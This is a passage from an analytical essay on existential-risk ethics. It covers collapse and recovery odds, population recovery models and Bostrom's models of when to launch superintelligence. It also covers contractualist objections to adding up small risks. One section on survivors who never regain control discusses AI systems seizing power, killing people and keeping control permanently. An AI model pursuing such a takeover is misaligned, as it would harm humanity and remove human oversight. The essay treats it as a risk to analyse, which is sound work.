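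In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez considered three catastrophes and asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
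| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and a severe nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. As few as 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate Earth. Survivors could live on stored food and other supplies for a year to a decade while they learned to farm. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. She also looked at cases that suggest survival would be harder, such as the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 explorers died in the Arctic, where local Inuit lived well because they knew how to hunt there.

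Her other main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out:

chance that every group dies out = 0.99^800 ≈ 1 in 3,000

If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 45%. Rodriguez finds such a high risk implausible for groups that large.

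This calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others. A disease or a hostile AI system could reach every group, unlike a local drought. If there were a 10% chance of something that would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 10%, however many groups there were.

Her findings are more reassuring about the species than about people alive today. Food, water and power systems might fail after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, even if it damaged no infrastructure. If they failed everywhere, she expects that several tens of millions of people would survive in the long run, enough for humanity to continue, but roughly 99% of the 4 billion initial survivors would die. She and most of the experts she spoke to think failure everywhere is very unlikely, because some regions would probably keep their systems running.

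Survivors would also have to rebuild. In a rough draft on technological stagnation from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considered whether survivors who lost industry and farming would ever regain modern technology. She expects farming to return wherever the climate allows, because people invented it independently in several places after the last ice age. But the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song dynasty China came close to one, while others think it needed a rare combination of resources, institutions and culture.

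She guessed that regaining modern technology would take 100 to 33,000 years. Later generations would have fewer easily reached natural resources, but they could use and study the machines, books and materials left behind. Assuming that only a natural disaster severe enough to cause extinction could stop them, and that the chance of one was 1 in 870,000 a year, she put the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%.

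Those odds are probably too high. Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, warning that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong and that she now thought stagnation was somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. The odds also leave out disasters that people cause. Survivors might fight over what was left, or use weapons left behind by fallen governments. A second pandemic would be more dangerous if only a few million people remained and they had no hospitals.

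Regaining today's technology would also bring back today's dangers. A rebuilt civilization might invent advanced AI again and face the same risk of takeover. For someone who cares about the long-run future, the chance of rebuilding therefore has to be combined with what happens afterwards:

share of future kept = chance of rebuilding × prospects of the new civilization relative to ours

If survivors have a 95% chance of rebuilding, and their civilization's prospects are 80% as good as ours, the catastrophe leaves 76% of the future's expected value. For a longtermist, losing the other 24% is enormous, even though recovery is very likely. The new civilization could instead have better prospects than ours if its people remembered the disaster and became more careful, but nobody knows whether that effect would outweigh the damage to its prospects.

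### Whether the population would catch up

Rebuilding technology doesn't guarantee that as many people will live in the future as would have otherwise. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023; book chapter 2025), Alexandrie and Eden use this point to challenge the case for putting extinction first. They accept that each additional good life is equally valuable whenever it is lived and that most lives will be in the far future, but question whether the population would recover.

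They begin with governments that want to save as many present lives as possible. Such governments would divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same expected number of people. If one danger would kill everyone and another would kill half of humanity, the last dollar spent on the second must reduce its probability by twice as much as the last dollar spent on the first reduces the probability of extinction.

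A longtermist with a small budget can add to either effort. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to what Alexandrie and Eden call the long-term value ratio:

ratio = share of long-run population lost ÷ share of present population lost

For extinction, the ratio of long-run loss to the share of people killed is 100% ÷ 100%, or 1. If half of humanity died and the population soon recovered, the long-run loss and the ratio would both be close to zero. But if the population stayed at half of what it would otherwise have been, the ratio would again be 1 (50% ÷ 50%), and the longtermist would have no reason to prefer preventing extinction.

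Whether the population recovers depends on how many children survivors have. If half of all people died and everything else stayed intact, each remaining worker would have twice as much land and machinery, so wages and average wealth would rise. Economists model the effect on family size in different ways.

| Main influence on family size | Population after half of humanity dies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
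| Social norms | Stays at half of what it would have been | 1 |
| Natural resources | Recovers | Below 1 |
| Wages and wealth | May end up below half | Can be above 1 |

If social norms determine how many children people want, higher wages don't lead survivors to have more. The population may still grow, but it will always be smaller than it would have been without the deaths.

In 1798, the economist Thomas Malthus argued that natural resources limit the population. In this model, survivors have more land and food each, so they can support larger families, and the population grows until it reaches the old limit. This is the only one of the three models that clearly predicts recovery. But it also implies that preventing the permanent destruction of farmland would have a ratio of 1, because losing that farmland would lower the limit.

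In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study modern families, parents value both children and their own consumption. Higher wages make children more affordable but also make time away from work more costly. Alexandrie and Eden ran the model with standard inputs and found that the population partly recovers after a loss of less than about 13%. After a larger loss, the cost of time away from work has the greater effect, and the long-run population falls by a larger share than the initial loss. The long-run loss is largest relative to the initial loss when about 35% of people die, or nearly 3 billion today. They warn that this result shows only that such a case is possible.

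Their more general result concerns disasters that destroy capital as well as lives, such as buildings and machines. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half the capital:

1. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before.
2. If halving both workers and capital halves output, output per person is unchanged, and so are wages and the return on savings.
3. Survivors therefore face the same costs and incomes as before, and choose families of the same size.
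4. The population stays at half of what it would otherwise have been.

The result holds whether norms or wages determine family size. It fails if a fixed supply of land limits the population, because survivors would have twice as much land each. The result suggests that wars and pandemics with the same death toll could have different long-run effects, because a pandemic leaves buildings and machines intact.

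The argument is clever, but a model of family choices is weak support for a claim about what happens "permanently". If the population would otherwise grow by 1% a year until it reached some limit, losing half its people would delay reaching that limit by about 70 years. Over a million years, that delay would reduce the number of future lives by less than 0.01%, and the ratio would be close to zero. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that AI could bring such limits back if machine labour expands until energy or land runs short. However, many countries now have too few births to replace their populations, so growth towards a limit is far from certain.

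Alexandrie and Eden also calculate the cost of adding a person permanently under the Barro-Becker model of family choices. A donor would pay about $5,000 to save a life with bed nets and provide another $40,000 of capital, so that the extra person doesn't lower capital per head. Spending $100 this way would save about 1/450 of a life. If that raised the population by the same proportion forever, and 10^24 people could live in the future, it would add 275 billion lives, more than 1,000 times a published estimate for $100 spent on preventing pandemics. They don't take the number literally, since it requires the model to hold indefinitely. On the present-people view, the package is a poor purchase, because the bed nets alone save the same life for a ninth of the price.

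### Projects that prevent more than one kind of disaster

Using the long-term value ratio means treating each danger as if it had its own budget, but real projects often reduce several dangers at once. Better vaccines could prevent an epidemic that kills a million people, a plague that kills billions and, less probably, a plague that kills everyone. A government can't divide its vaccine budget among these disasters, so it can't balance the benefit of the last dollar spent on each.

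A project's value to a longtermist is then an average over everything it prevents. Suppose a vaccine programme cuts the chance of a plague that kills 30% of humanity by 0.1 percentage points, and the chance of one that kills everyone by 0.001 points. Suppose also that survivors of the smaller plague recover well enough for humanity to lose only 5% of its long-run future:

future saved from the smaller plague = 0.1 points × 5% = 0.005 points

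future saved from extinction = 0.001 points × 100% = 0.001 points

On these invented numbers, five-sixths of the programme's long-run benefit comes from preventing a disaster with survivors, because that disaster is much more likely than extinction. If humanity would lose only 0.1% of its future in that disaster, almost all of the benefit would come from preventing extinction.

Combining dangers this way tends to shrink the differences between projects, because money spent on preventing extinction usually prevents smaller disasters too, and money spent on preventing smaller disasters may also prevent extinction. This weakens Alexandrie and Eden's reason for thinking another project could do more good than extinction prevention, and equally weakens the case for treating extinction prevention as unique.

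Governments also probably haven't balanced their spending, given how little they spend on AI safety. If they haven't, a donor can't tell from the ratio alone where the next dollar would do the most good.

### When survivors never regain control

The evidence on recovery mostly concerns disasters that end. A plague dies out, soot settles out of the air, and survivors can start rebuilding. After an AI takeover, the systems that caused the disaster would still be there.

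The death toll is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI disaster is existential. Suppose a plague kills 4 billion people, and the survivors rebuild within a few centuries. Suppose instead that AI systems seize power, kill 80 million people and never give up control. The plague kills 50 times as many, but only the takeover permanently takes away humanity's power to decide its future. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, which is consistent with some takeovers killing very few people.

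In such a case, Alexandrie and Eden's ratio can be much higher than 1. If AI systems killed 1% of people and then kept the human population at a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, the long-run loss would be 90% and the ratio would be 90. By their reasoning, a longtermist could value additional government spending against this kind of takeover more than additional spending against sudden extinction.

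Control by AI systems might not last forever, because they could break down, fight one another or hand power back. But people would have much less influence over whether any of this happened than over how they rebuilt after a plague.

A takeover also complicates Parfit's comparison, because AI systems could build a civilization of their own even if every human died. A classical utilitarian would care whether those systems were conscious and had good lives, and someone who values science and art might care whether the systems would continue them in any form worth having. If so, less would be lost than Parfit supposed. If the systems felt nothing, or had lives full of suffering, the loss could be as large as the one he described or larger.

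On the present-people view, the plague is usually the worse disaster, but losing control still matters if it makes survivors' lives worse. If 8 billion people survived but the rest of their lives were 10% less worth living, the total loss would be comparable to 800 million deaths. If AI systems treated people well, the loss could be small, and some people might live better than before. Nobody can reliably estimate this loss, so a present-people calculation that counts only deaths could greatly underestimate the harm of a takeover.

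### Refuges and misuse safeguards

The choice between these views matters most for projects that protect the species without protecting many people. If Rodriguez is right, a refuge for 10,000 people would prevent extinction only if tens of thousands of people or fewer survived outside it. If 800,000 people survived outside, the refuge would add about 1% to their number. It could add useful skills and equipment, but humanity would probably survive without it.

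Safeguards that stop people from using AI to make weapons have almost the opposite effects. The table compares two invented projects. One builds a refuge that has a 10% chance of saving humanity from an otherwise fatal disaster, which itself has a 0.1% chance of happening. The other pays for safeguards that cut the chance of a plague killing a billion people by 0.01 percentage points, and 5% of such plagues would permanently prevent recovery.

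| Project | Expected present lives saved | Cut in existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuge | 1 | 0.01 points |
| Misuse safeguards | 100,000 | 0.0005 points |

If the projects cost the same, someone who counts only present people should choose the safeguards, which do 100,000 times as much good by that measure. A longtermist should choose the refuge, which reduces existential risk 20 times as much. The refuge's advantage would shrink if recovery were harder than Rodriguez thinks, but even if survivors never recovered from such plagues, the safeguards would reduce existential risk only as much as the refuge does.

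The two views are less likely to disagree about an AI takeover. A refuge would offer little protection against a hostile system that controlled the world outside it. Alignment research, if it worked, could prevent the deaths and keep humans in control, so both a longtermist and someone who counts only present people would have reason to fund it.

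## The lives advanced AI might save, and the price of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, someone who counts only people alive today has to weigh them against the deaths AI might cause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes this comparison for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He finds that people now alive would probably live longer on average if it arrived fairly soon, even if it carried a high risk of annihilation.

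Nick Bostrom is better known for arguing from the huge number of people who might live in the future. In 2003 he showed that counting those people can make even very long delays worthwhile if they lower existential risk. His new paper deliberately leaves future people out.

Each day 170,000 people die, or 62 million a year. The AI catastrophe in the running example has 80 million expected deaths. If AI would prevent every ordinary death from the day of its launch, a delay of about 16 months would lose as many lives as it could save by removing the risk entirely. If AI would prevent only a tenth of ordinary deaths, the delay could last about 13 years before it lost that many.

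### Launching now or never

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the comparison to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease anyway. His first model has only two options, launching now and never launching. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has another 40 years to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

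If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself turns out to be incurable, the limit is much lower:

(1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x < 33%

Making life better as well as longer raises both limits. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the limits become 98.6% and 66.7%.

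Bostrom replied to many of the readers who debated these numbers under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that the model shows only that life expectancy would still rise at a 97% risk, not that such a risk is "acceptable". He also said he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily.

The assumption that matters most is that a successful launch would cure ageing. If there is only a 10% chance of that, and people otherwise still have 40 years left, the average after a successful launch is 176 years and the limit falls to 77%. Many people also care less about years far in the future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years now, and 40 years are worth about 18. Combining that discount with the 10% chance of a cure lowers the limit from 97% to about 7%.

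Even 7% is above the 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 that the median AI expert gave, so launching would still be better than never launching. But hardly anyone proposes never launching, so the practical disagreement is about how long to wait. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### How long to wait

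In Bostrom's second model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes at 2.5% a year (1 in 40). He looks for the launch date that maximises:

expected years of life = years lived before launch + chance of living until launch × (1 − risk at launch) × 1,400

Waiting helps for as long as it removes risk faster than ordinary deaths remove people. Solving for the best date gives the risk at which to launch:

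risk at launch = (2.5% − 0.07%) ÷ (2.5% + rate at which the risk falls)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year (a continuous rate of 10.5%), waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 18.6%. Developers should therefore wait about eight months to launch a system with a 20% risk, and should launch a system with a 10% risk immediately.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 95% risk now |
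|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

A long delay in launching advanced AI makes sense only when the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. A short delay is enough if safety work progresses quickly, and if it progresses very slowly, people AI might have saved die during the delay while AI becomes barely any safer.

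The 2.5% death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Bostrom gets it by assuming that a person with 40 years left is equally likely to die in any year. But the actual rate is about 0.76%, or 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, because many people are young and will not die for decades. With 0.76% in the same formula, the risk at which to launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best wait for a system with a 20% risk rises from eight months to about 11 years. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

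The change also matters at lower risks. At the running example's 2% risk, waiting is worthwhile under Bostrom's death rate only if safety work cuts the risk by about 70% a year. Under the actual death rate, a cut of about 28% a year is enough.

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one at a time. The table uses his original death rate and shows the best wait when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

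| What the model includes | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also life twice as good after success | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also less value for each added year | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that AI might add but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. It can instead favour moving sooner if life after success is much better than life now, because an impatient person wants the better life to start early. The last refinement reflects how most people would value ten extra years more if they expected to live 30 years than if they expected to live 1,390. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining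 lifespan and dying at once.

### Moving fast and pausing at the end

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to deploy. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on stronger ones. Afterwards they can test the system itself and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

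In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away. Safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until the system exists, at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after that, by 25% over the following year, and slowly from then on. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to about 39% by the time the system is ready. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years and brings the risk down to about 20%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about nine months.

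If decision-makers could also speed up development, the best policy in Bostrom's model is to skip the five years and pause for the same 1.3 years at the end.

The advice depends on invented rates of progress and, again, on the death rate. If the risk starts at 50%, skipping the five years would raise the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, 12% of people now alive would die during those five years, so hurrying looks worthwhile. At the actual rate, about 4% would die, which is less than the six points of added risk, so hurrying would be a mistake if only years of life counted. The case for a pause at the end still holds at the actual rate, since fewer people would die during any pause.

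Safety tests can make the pause more useful, because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results. When Bostrom adds imperfect tests to the five-year scenario, the average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In a scenario where the system already exists and safety progress stays faster for longer, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increase the risk.

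Real pauses could also go wrong in ways the model doesn't include, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving during a ban, so that AI advances very rapidly when the ban ends. A temporary measure might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce the pause. He thinks the safest kind of pause is for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause can last only as long as the lead, and he estimates that current leads are a few months.

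### If a failed launch leaves survivors

Bostrom's main calculations treat failure as the death of everyone. Suppose instead that a failed launch kills half of humanity and leaves the survivors with the 40 years they would have had anyway. Each person then has an average of 20 years after a failure instead of none:

(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × 20 > 40, so x < 98.6%

(1 − x) × 60 + x × 20 > 40, so x < 50%

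The table also gives the best wait for a system with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, using Bostrom's death rate.

| | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk worth taking, if failure kills everyone | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Highest risk worth taking, if failure kills half | 98.6% | 50% |
| Best wait, if failure kills everyone | 8 months | 10.8 years |
| Best wait, if failure kills half | 6 months | 7 years |

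On the present-people view, the case for delay is weaker if AI would kill billions than if it would kill everyone. The difference is small if success brings 1,400 years of life, because survivors of a failed launch would still miss out on the extra centuries, but much larger if success brings only 20 more years. How much AI could extend life matters more than whether a failure would leave survivors.

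Survivors might live fewer than 40 more years, because many could die if food and power supplies collapsed. If they had only 20 years left, the 50% limit would fall to 40%.

A failure could also leave people alive but miserable, which might be far worse than death. One commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If success brought 60 years of life and failure left everyone with 40 years as bad as ordinary life is good, the limit would fall to 20%. If the medicine that let people live 1,400 years after a success could also prolong their misery for 1,400 years after a failure, the limit would be 49% instead of 97%.

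Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of people killed. A reader objected that his first model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a plan to kill 97% of people for certain and give the rest 1,400 years of life. The reader argued that nearly everyone would find that plan monstrous, even though it is better in one respect, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the expected results are the same. He added that the plan would treat people very unequally, which many would count against it. Both replies appeal to values that the model leaves out, so they are reasons not to base a decision on life expectancy alone.

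### Safety work that doesn't slow AI

The benefits that make delay expensive also make safety more valuable. If success brings 1,400 years and failure kills everyone, removing one percentage point of risk is worth:

1% × 1,400 = 14 years of life per person

If people would have only their ordinary 40 years either way, the same reduction is worth 1% × 40, or 0.4 years. Safety work is therefore worth 35 times as much to an optimist about AI medicine as to someone who expects AI to leave lifespans unchanged, provided that the work doesn't delay the medicine.

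The $10 billion programme in the running example would cost about $1.20 per person alive and lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points. If failure would kill half of humanity and success would bring 1,400 years of life, the programme would give each person an average of about 100 more days. If success left lifespans unchanged, the average gain would be about a day and a half.

A child who survives malaria could live to receive the same treatments, so counting them also raises the value of health charities. On these assumptions, safety work costs about $4.40 per year of life and the charities about $3.60. Safety work is still the worse buy, but by a much smaller margin than when it cost $12,500 per life against the charities' $5,000. The gap narrows because preventing a catastrophe also preserves the treatments for people who would have survived it.

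To be worthwhile, a delay has to reduce risk by much more than a spending programme does. At today's death rate, and with 1,400 years of life at stake for each person, a one-year delay breaks even only if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by about 0.7 percentage points. If that risk is 2%, the delay has to remove about a third of it. The $10 billion programme removes a hundredth of it and is still easily worth the money to a government that counts everyone's lives. Someone can therefore consistently support far more safety spending and oppose a pause, as Shulman does.

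Some safety measures also cause delay. For example, a company that holds back a finished model for three months of safety tests postpones whatever good the model would do. Other policies slow AI without aiming to make it safer, such as the taxes on data centres and limits on chip exports that Bostrom mentions. On the present-people view, the delay counts against all of these measures. Training a model to refuse a terrorist's requests, however, may cause almost no delay.

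### Whether the benefit is wealth or longer life

AI might make people rich without making them live much longer. Charles Jones, the economist whose 2025 model estimates how much to spend on safety, studied that possibility in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction each year. The best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner can accept a much larger total risk.

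This is because, as people get richer, extra years of life keep their value better than extra money does. If the utility function (the curve relating consumption to well-being) flattens quickly, even enormous economic growth adds little to a comfortable life.

Suppose AI makes everyone far richer, but this makes life only 10% better. With no change in lifespan, the highest risk worth taking is:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.1 = 9%

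If AI also extends the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit rises to 39%. If wealth made life twice as good, the limit would be 50% even without any gain in lifespan. These figures are invented and apply to a single launch, not to the yearly risk that Jones studied, but they illustrate both of his findings. Someone who expects AI to bring mostly growth should accept much less risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

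### Whether the cures would come, and for whom

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then be delivered around the world. The same doubt applies to superintelligence, but his models assume that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. Suppose instead that the cure takes ten years to reach people, who die at the model's rate of 2.5% a year while they wait. Life expectancy after a successful launch then falls from 1,400 years to about 1,100, and the 97% limit drops by less than a percentage point. In this model, the speed of the cure matters much less than whether a cure for ageing comes at all.

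Other research might also extend life, which would make waiting safer. One commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper considers many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom does model the effect. If the ordinary death rate fell to its post-AI level just as the system became ready, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer waits, but said it had been slow so far. He gave no probability, an important omission because today's young adults have decades in which such treatments might arrive.

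Another commenter doubted that everyone would get the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest risk worth taking would be roughly 1 in 80,000. In a less extreme case, where one person in ten got the treatments, the limit would be 77%, the same as with a 10% chance of a cure for everyone. But that limit is based on average life expectancy, and the other nine people in ten would face the full risk of dying in a failed launch and gain nothing.

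How much a person loses by waiting also depends on age. In the model, success lowers the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so someone who is already 20 and healthy loses almost nothing by waiting a year. Someone who is dying may have no other chance. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the view that years beyond about 70 add little to a person's life, which would favour longer waits. He argues that people may value extra years at 80 less because of illness and loneliness, and that advanced medicine could remove much of that.

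### Consent and what people want

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. He doubts that ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in order to live to 1,000. He rejects the paternalism of overriding them for the sake of their own life expectancy.

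Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A surgical patient decides whether to have the operation, but Bostrom's analysis in effect lets a planner decide for everyone by adding up years of life. People also want things that this sum leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, the world's survival, and perhaps a world they can understand.

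Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. His calculations can inform a choice about AI in the same way, whoever ought to make it. He also argues that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier launch for their ageing parents' sake, and that these two effects roughly cancel out. He also suggested that AI could explain the world to people better than anyone does now.

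The reply about families is only partly convincing. It covers relatives who are already alive, but many people also want children they haven't had yet, or care whether anyone will be around after them. These are wishes of people alive today, and an early launch that killed everyone would defeat them. The objection about consent is stronger, because a higher average lifespan doesn't give a company the right to risk the lives of people who would refuse. A permanent ban would raise a similar problem for people who are dying and would rather take the risk.

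Häggström also objects to leaving out future generations. He worries that policymakers will treat the paper as a reason to hurry, while Bostrom can always answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom did answer much like that, writing that he would not defend the present-people view as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks its consequences are worth knowing because it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also says in the paper that its models support no particular policy. Some readers found this inadequate, because the paper states conclusions such as the surgery comparison without repeating that they depend on the present-people view.

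One reader tested how much the result depends on ignoring future people by rerunning the second model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. For a system whose risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell to about 6%.

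## Whether small risks to billions can be added up

The $10 billion programme in the running example saves 800,000 expected lives, but it hardly changes any one person's chance of dying. It cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, and a catastrophe would kill about half of humanity, so each person's chance of dying falls by about 1 in 10,000. Spending the same money on bed nets would save about 2 million people from a much larger individual risk. If each net protects one child, it lowers that child's chance of dying by roughly 1 in 900.

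The figure of 800,000 comes from adding up 8 billion tiny reductions in risk. Some philosophers reject such sums, and others allow only some. They could accept every number in the running example and still refuse to fund the programme.

### Refusing or limiting the sum

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who each need a fifth. He would flip a coin. Nobody would suffer more than one death, so he didn't consider the deaths of the five a greater loss than the death of the one. On his view, the fact that 2 million is more than 800,000 is no reason to choose bed nets, and the size of the 800,000 is no reason to choose safety work.

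T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is less extreme. It holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only to what a principle would do to them personally, and decision-makers have to compare the objections one at a time. Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) illustrates the appeal of this with a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but that would delay all the passengers. However many passengers there are, their delays don't seem to add up to a reason to let the man die.

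Scanlon lets numbers matter when the harms are equal. If we can save either one person or two from the same harm, the extra person breaks the tie in favor of saving the two. Partially aggregative views also allow smaller harms to be added up if they are serious enough compared with the largest one. Saving ten people from quadriplegia can then outweigh saving one from death, but preventing headaches cannot, however many there are.

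If the programme were certain to save 800,000 people and the nets 2 million, Scanlon's view would favour the nets. But nobody can be certain what the programme will do, so contractualists also need a way to compare claims under risk.

### Judging claims before or after the outcome

*Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran, 2022) adapts a case from the philosopher Norman Daniels. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs five doses of medicine to survive. Five healthy people could each take one dose as a vaccine. Without the vaccine, exactly one of them will get the disease, but nobody knows which.

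On the *ex ante* reading, the strength of a claim depends on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Bernard's claim is then the strongest, because the medicine saves him from near-certain death and each of the others from a one-in-five risk. On the *ex post* reading, it depends on what will happen to people. The two sides are then equal, because one person will die whether the medicine goes to Bernard or to the others.

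Johann Frick defended the *ex ante* reading in a 2015 paper, "Contractualism and Social Risk". On this reading, air travel is acceptable because each passenger gladly takes a tiny risk of death for a faster journey, even though some passengers will eventually die. But the reading has trouble with another of Curran's cases, in which one person in a group of a million will die unless everyone takes a pill that causes nausea. For each person, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death, so nobody has an *ex ante* claim to the pill, even though someone will certainly die without it.

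In the running example, the *ex ante* reading favours the nets, because 1 in 900 is a larger reduction than 1 in 10,000. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets) asks what anyone could say to a desperately poor person whose child may die because the money went to reducing existential risk. That is a fair question, but someone with a fatal illness could ask the people buying nets the same thing. The *ex ante* reading then has a result that is very hard to accept. If curing that one patient cost $10 billion, it would favour the cure over nets that save 2 million children, because no child's risk falls by anything close to 100%.

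The *ex ante* reading favours safety work much more when the people it protects also pay for it. If the US government funded the whole programme, each American would pay about $30 for a 1-in-10,000 reduction in the risk of death. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a life, that reduction is worth $1,420. This is a good deal for each American, whether or not benefits to different people can be added up. Objections to adding up small risks are therefore strongest when the money would otherwise save people in much greater danger.

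### Curran's argument against preventing catastrophes

Curran argues that the *ex post* reading doesn't help defenders of safety work, even though a catastrophe's victims would lose as much as anyone can. In her main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay for either treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people. It would save 50 expected lives, five times as many as the treatment.

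If each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 people, and their *ex post* claims would outweigh those of the ten patients. But the 100 million share a single risk, so either all of them die or none do, and there is no outcome in which the research saves exactly 50. Curran therefore gives each of the 100 million a claim against death, then discounts it by the probability that the research makes no difference. This leaves each claim at 0.00005% of its full strength, far too weak to compete with a patient's.

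She directs her argument at longtermism, but it also applies to the present-people view, because the people in the example face the danger within their own lifetimes. The table shows both readings applied to the running example, and also includes emergency food plans that would cut the death toll by 1%.

| Use of $10 billion | Expected lives saved | Cut in each person's risk (*ex ante*) | Strength of each victim's claim (*ex post*) |
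|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the chance of catastrophe by 1% | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Cut the death toll by 1% | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| Bed nets | 2 million | 1 in 900 | Nearly 100% |

The nets are the better choice on both readings, as they are when a donor counts expected lives. The disagreement would affect the decision if the alternative were a hospital treatment costing $100,000 per life. The $10 billion would save 100,000 patients, so someone who adds up the risks would favor AI safety by eight to one, while someone who follows Curran's reasoning would choose the patients.

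Partially aggregative views could still justify the AI programme by letting the weak claims add up. Curran rules this out with a test based on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's work. A person's claim to avoid a harm or risk counts against saving someone else's life only if that person could permissibly refuse to bear it to save that life. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road. He ought to cross despite a tiny risk of being killed, so his claim to avoid that risk doesn't count against the child's.

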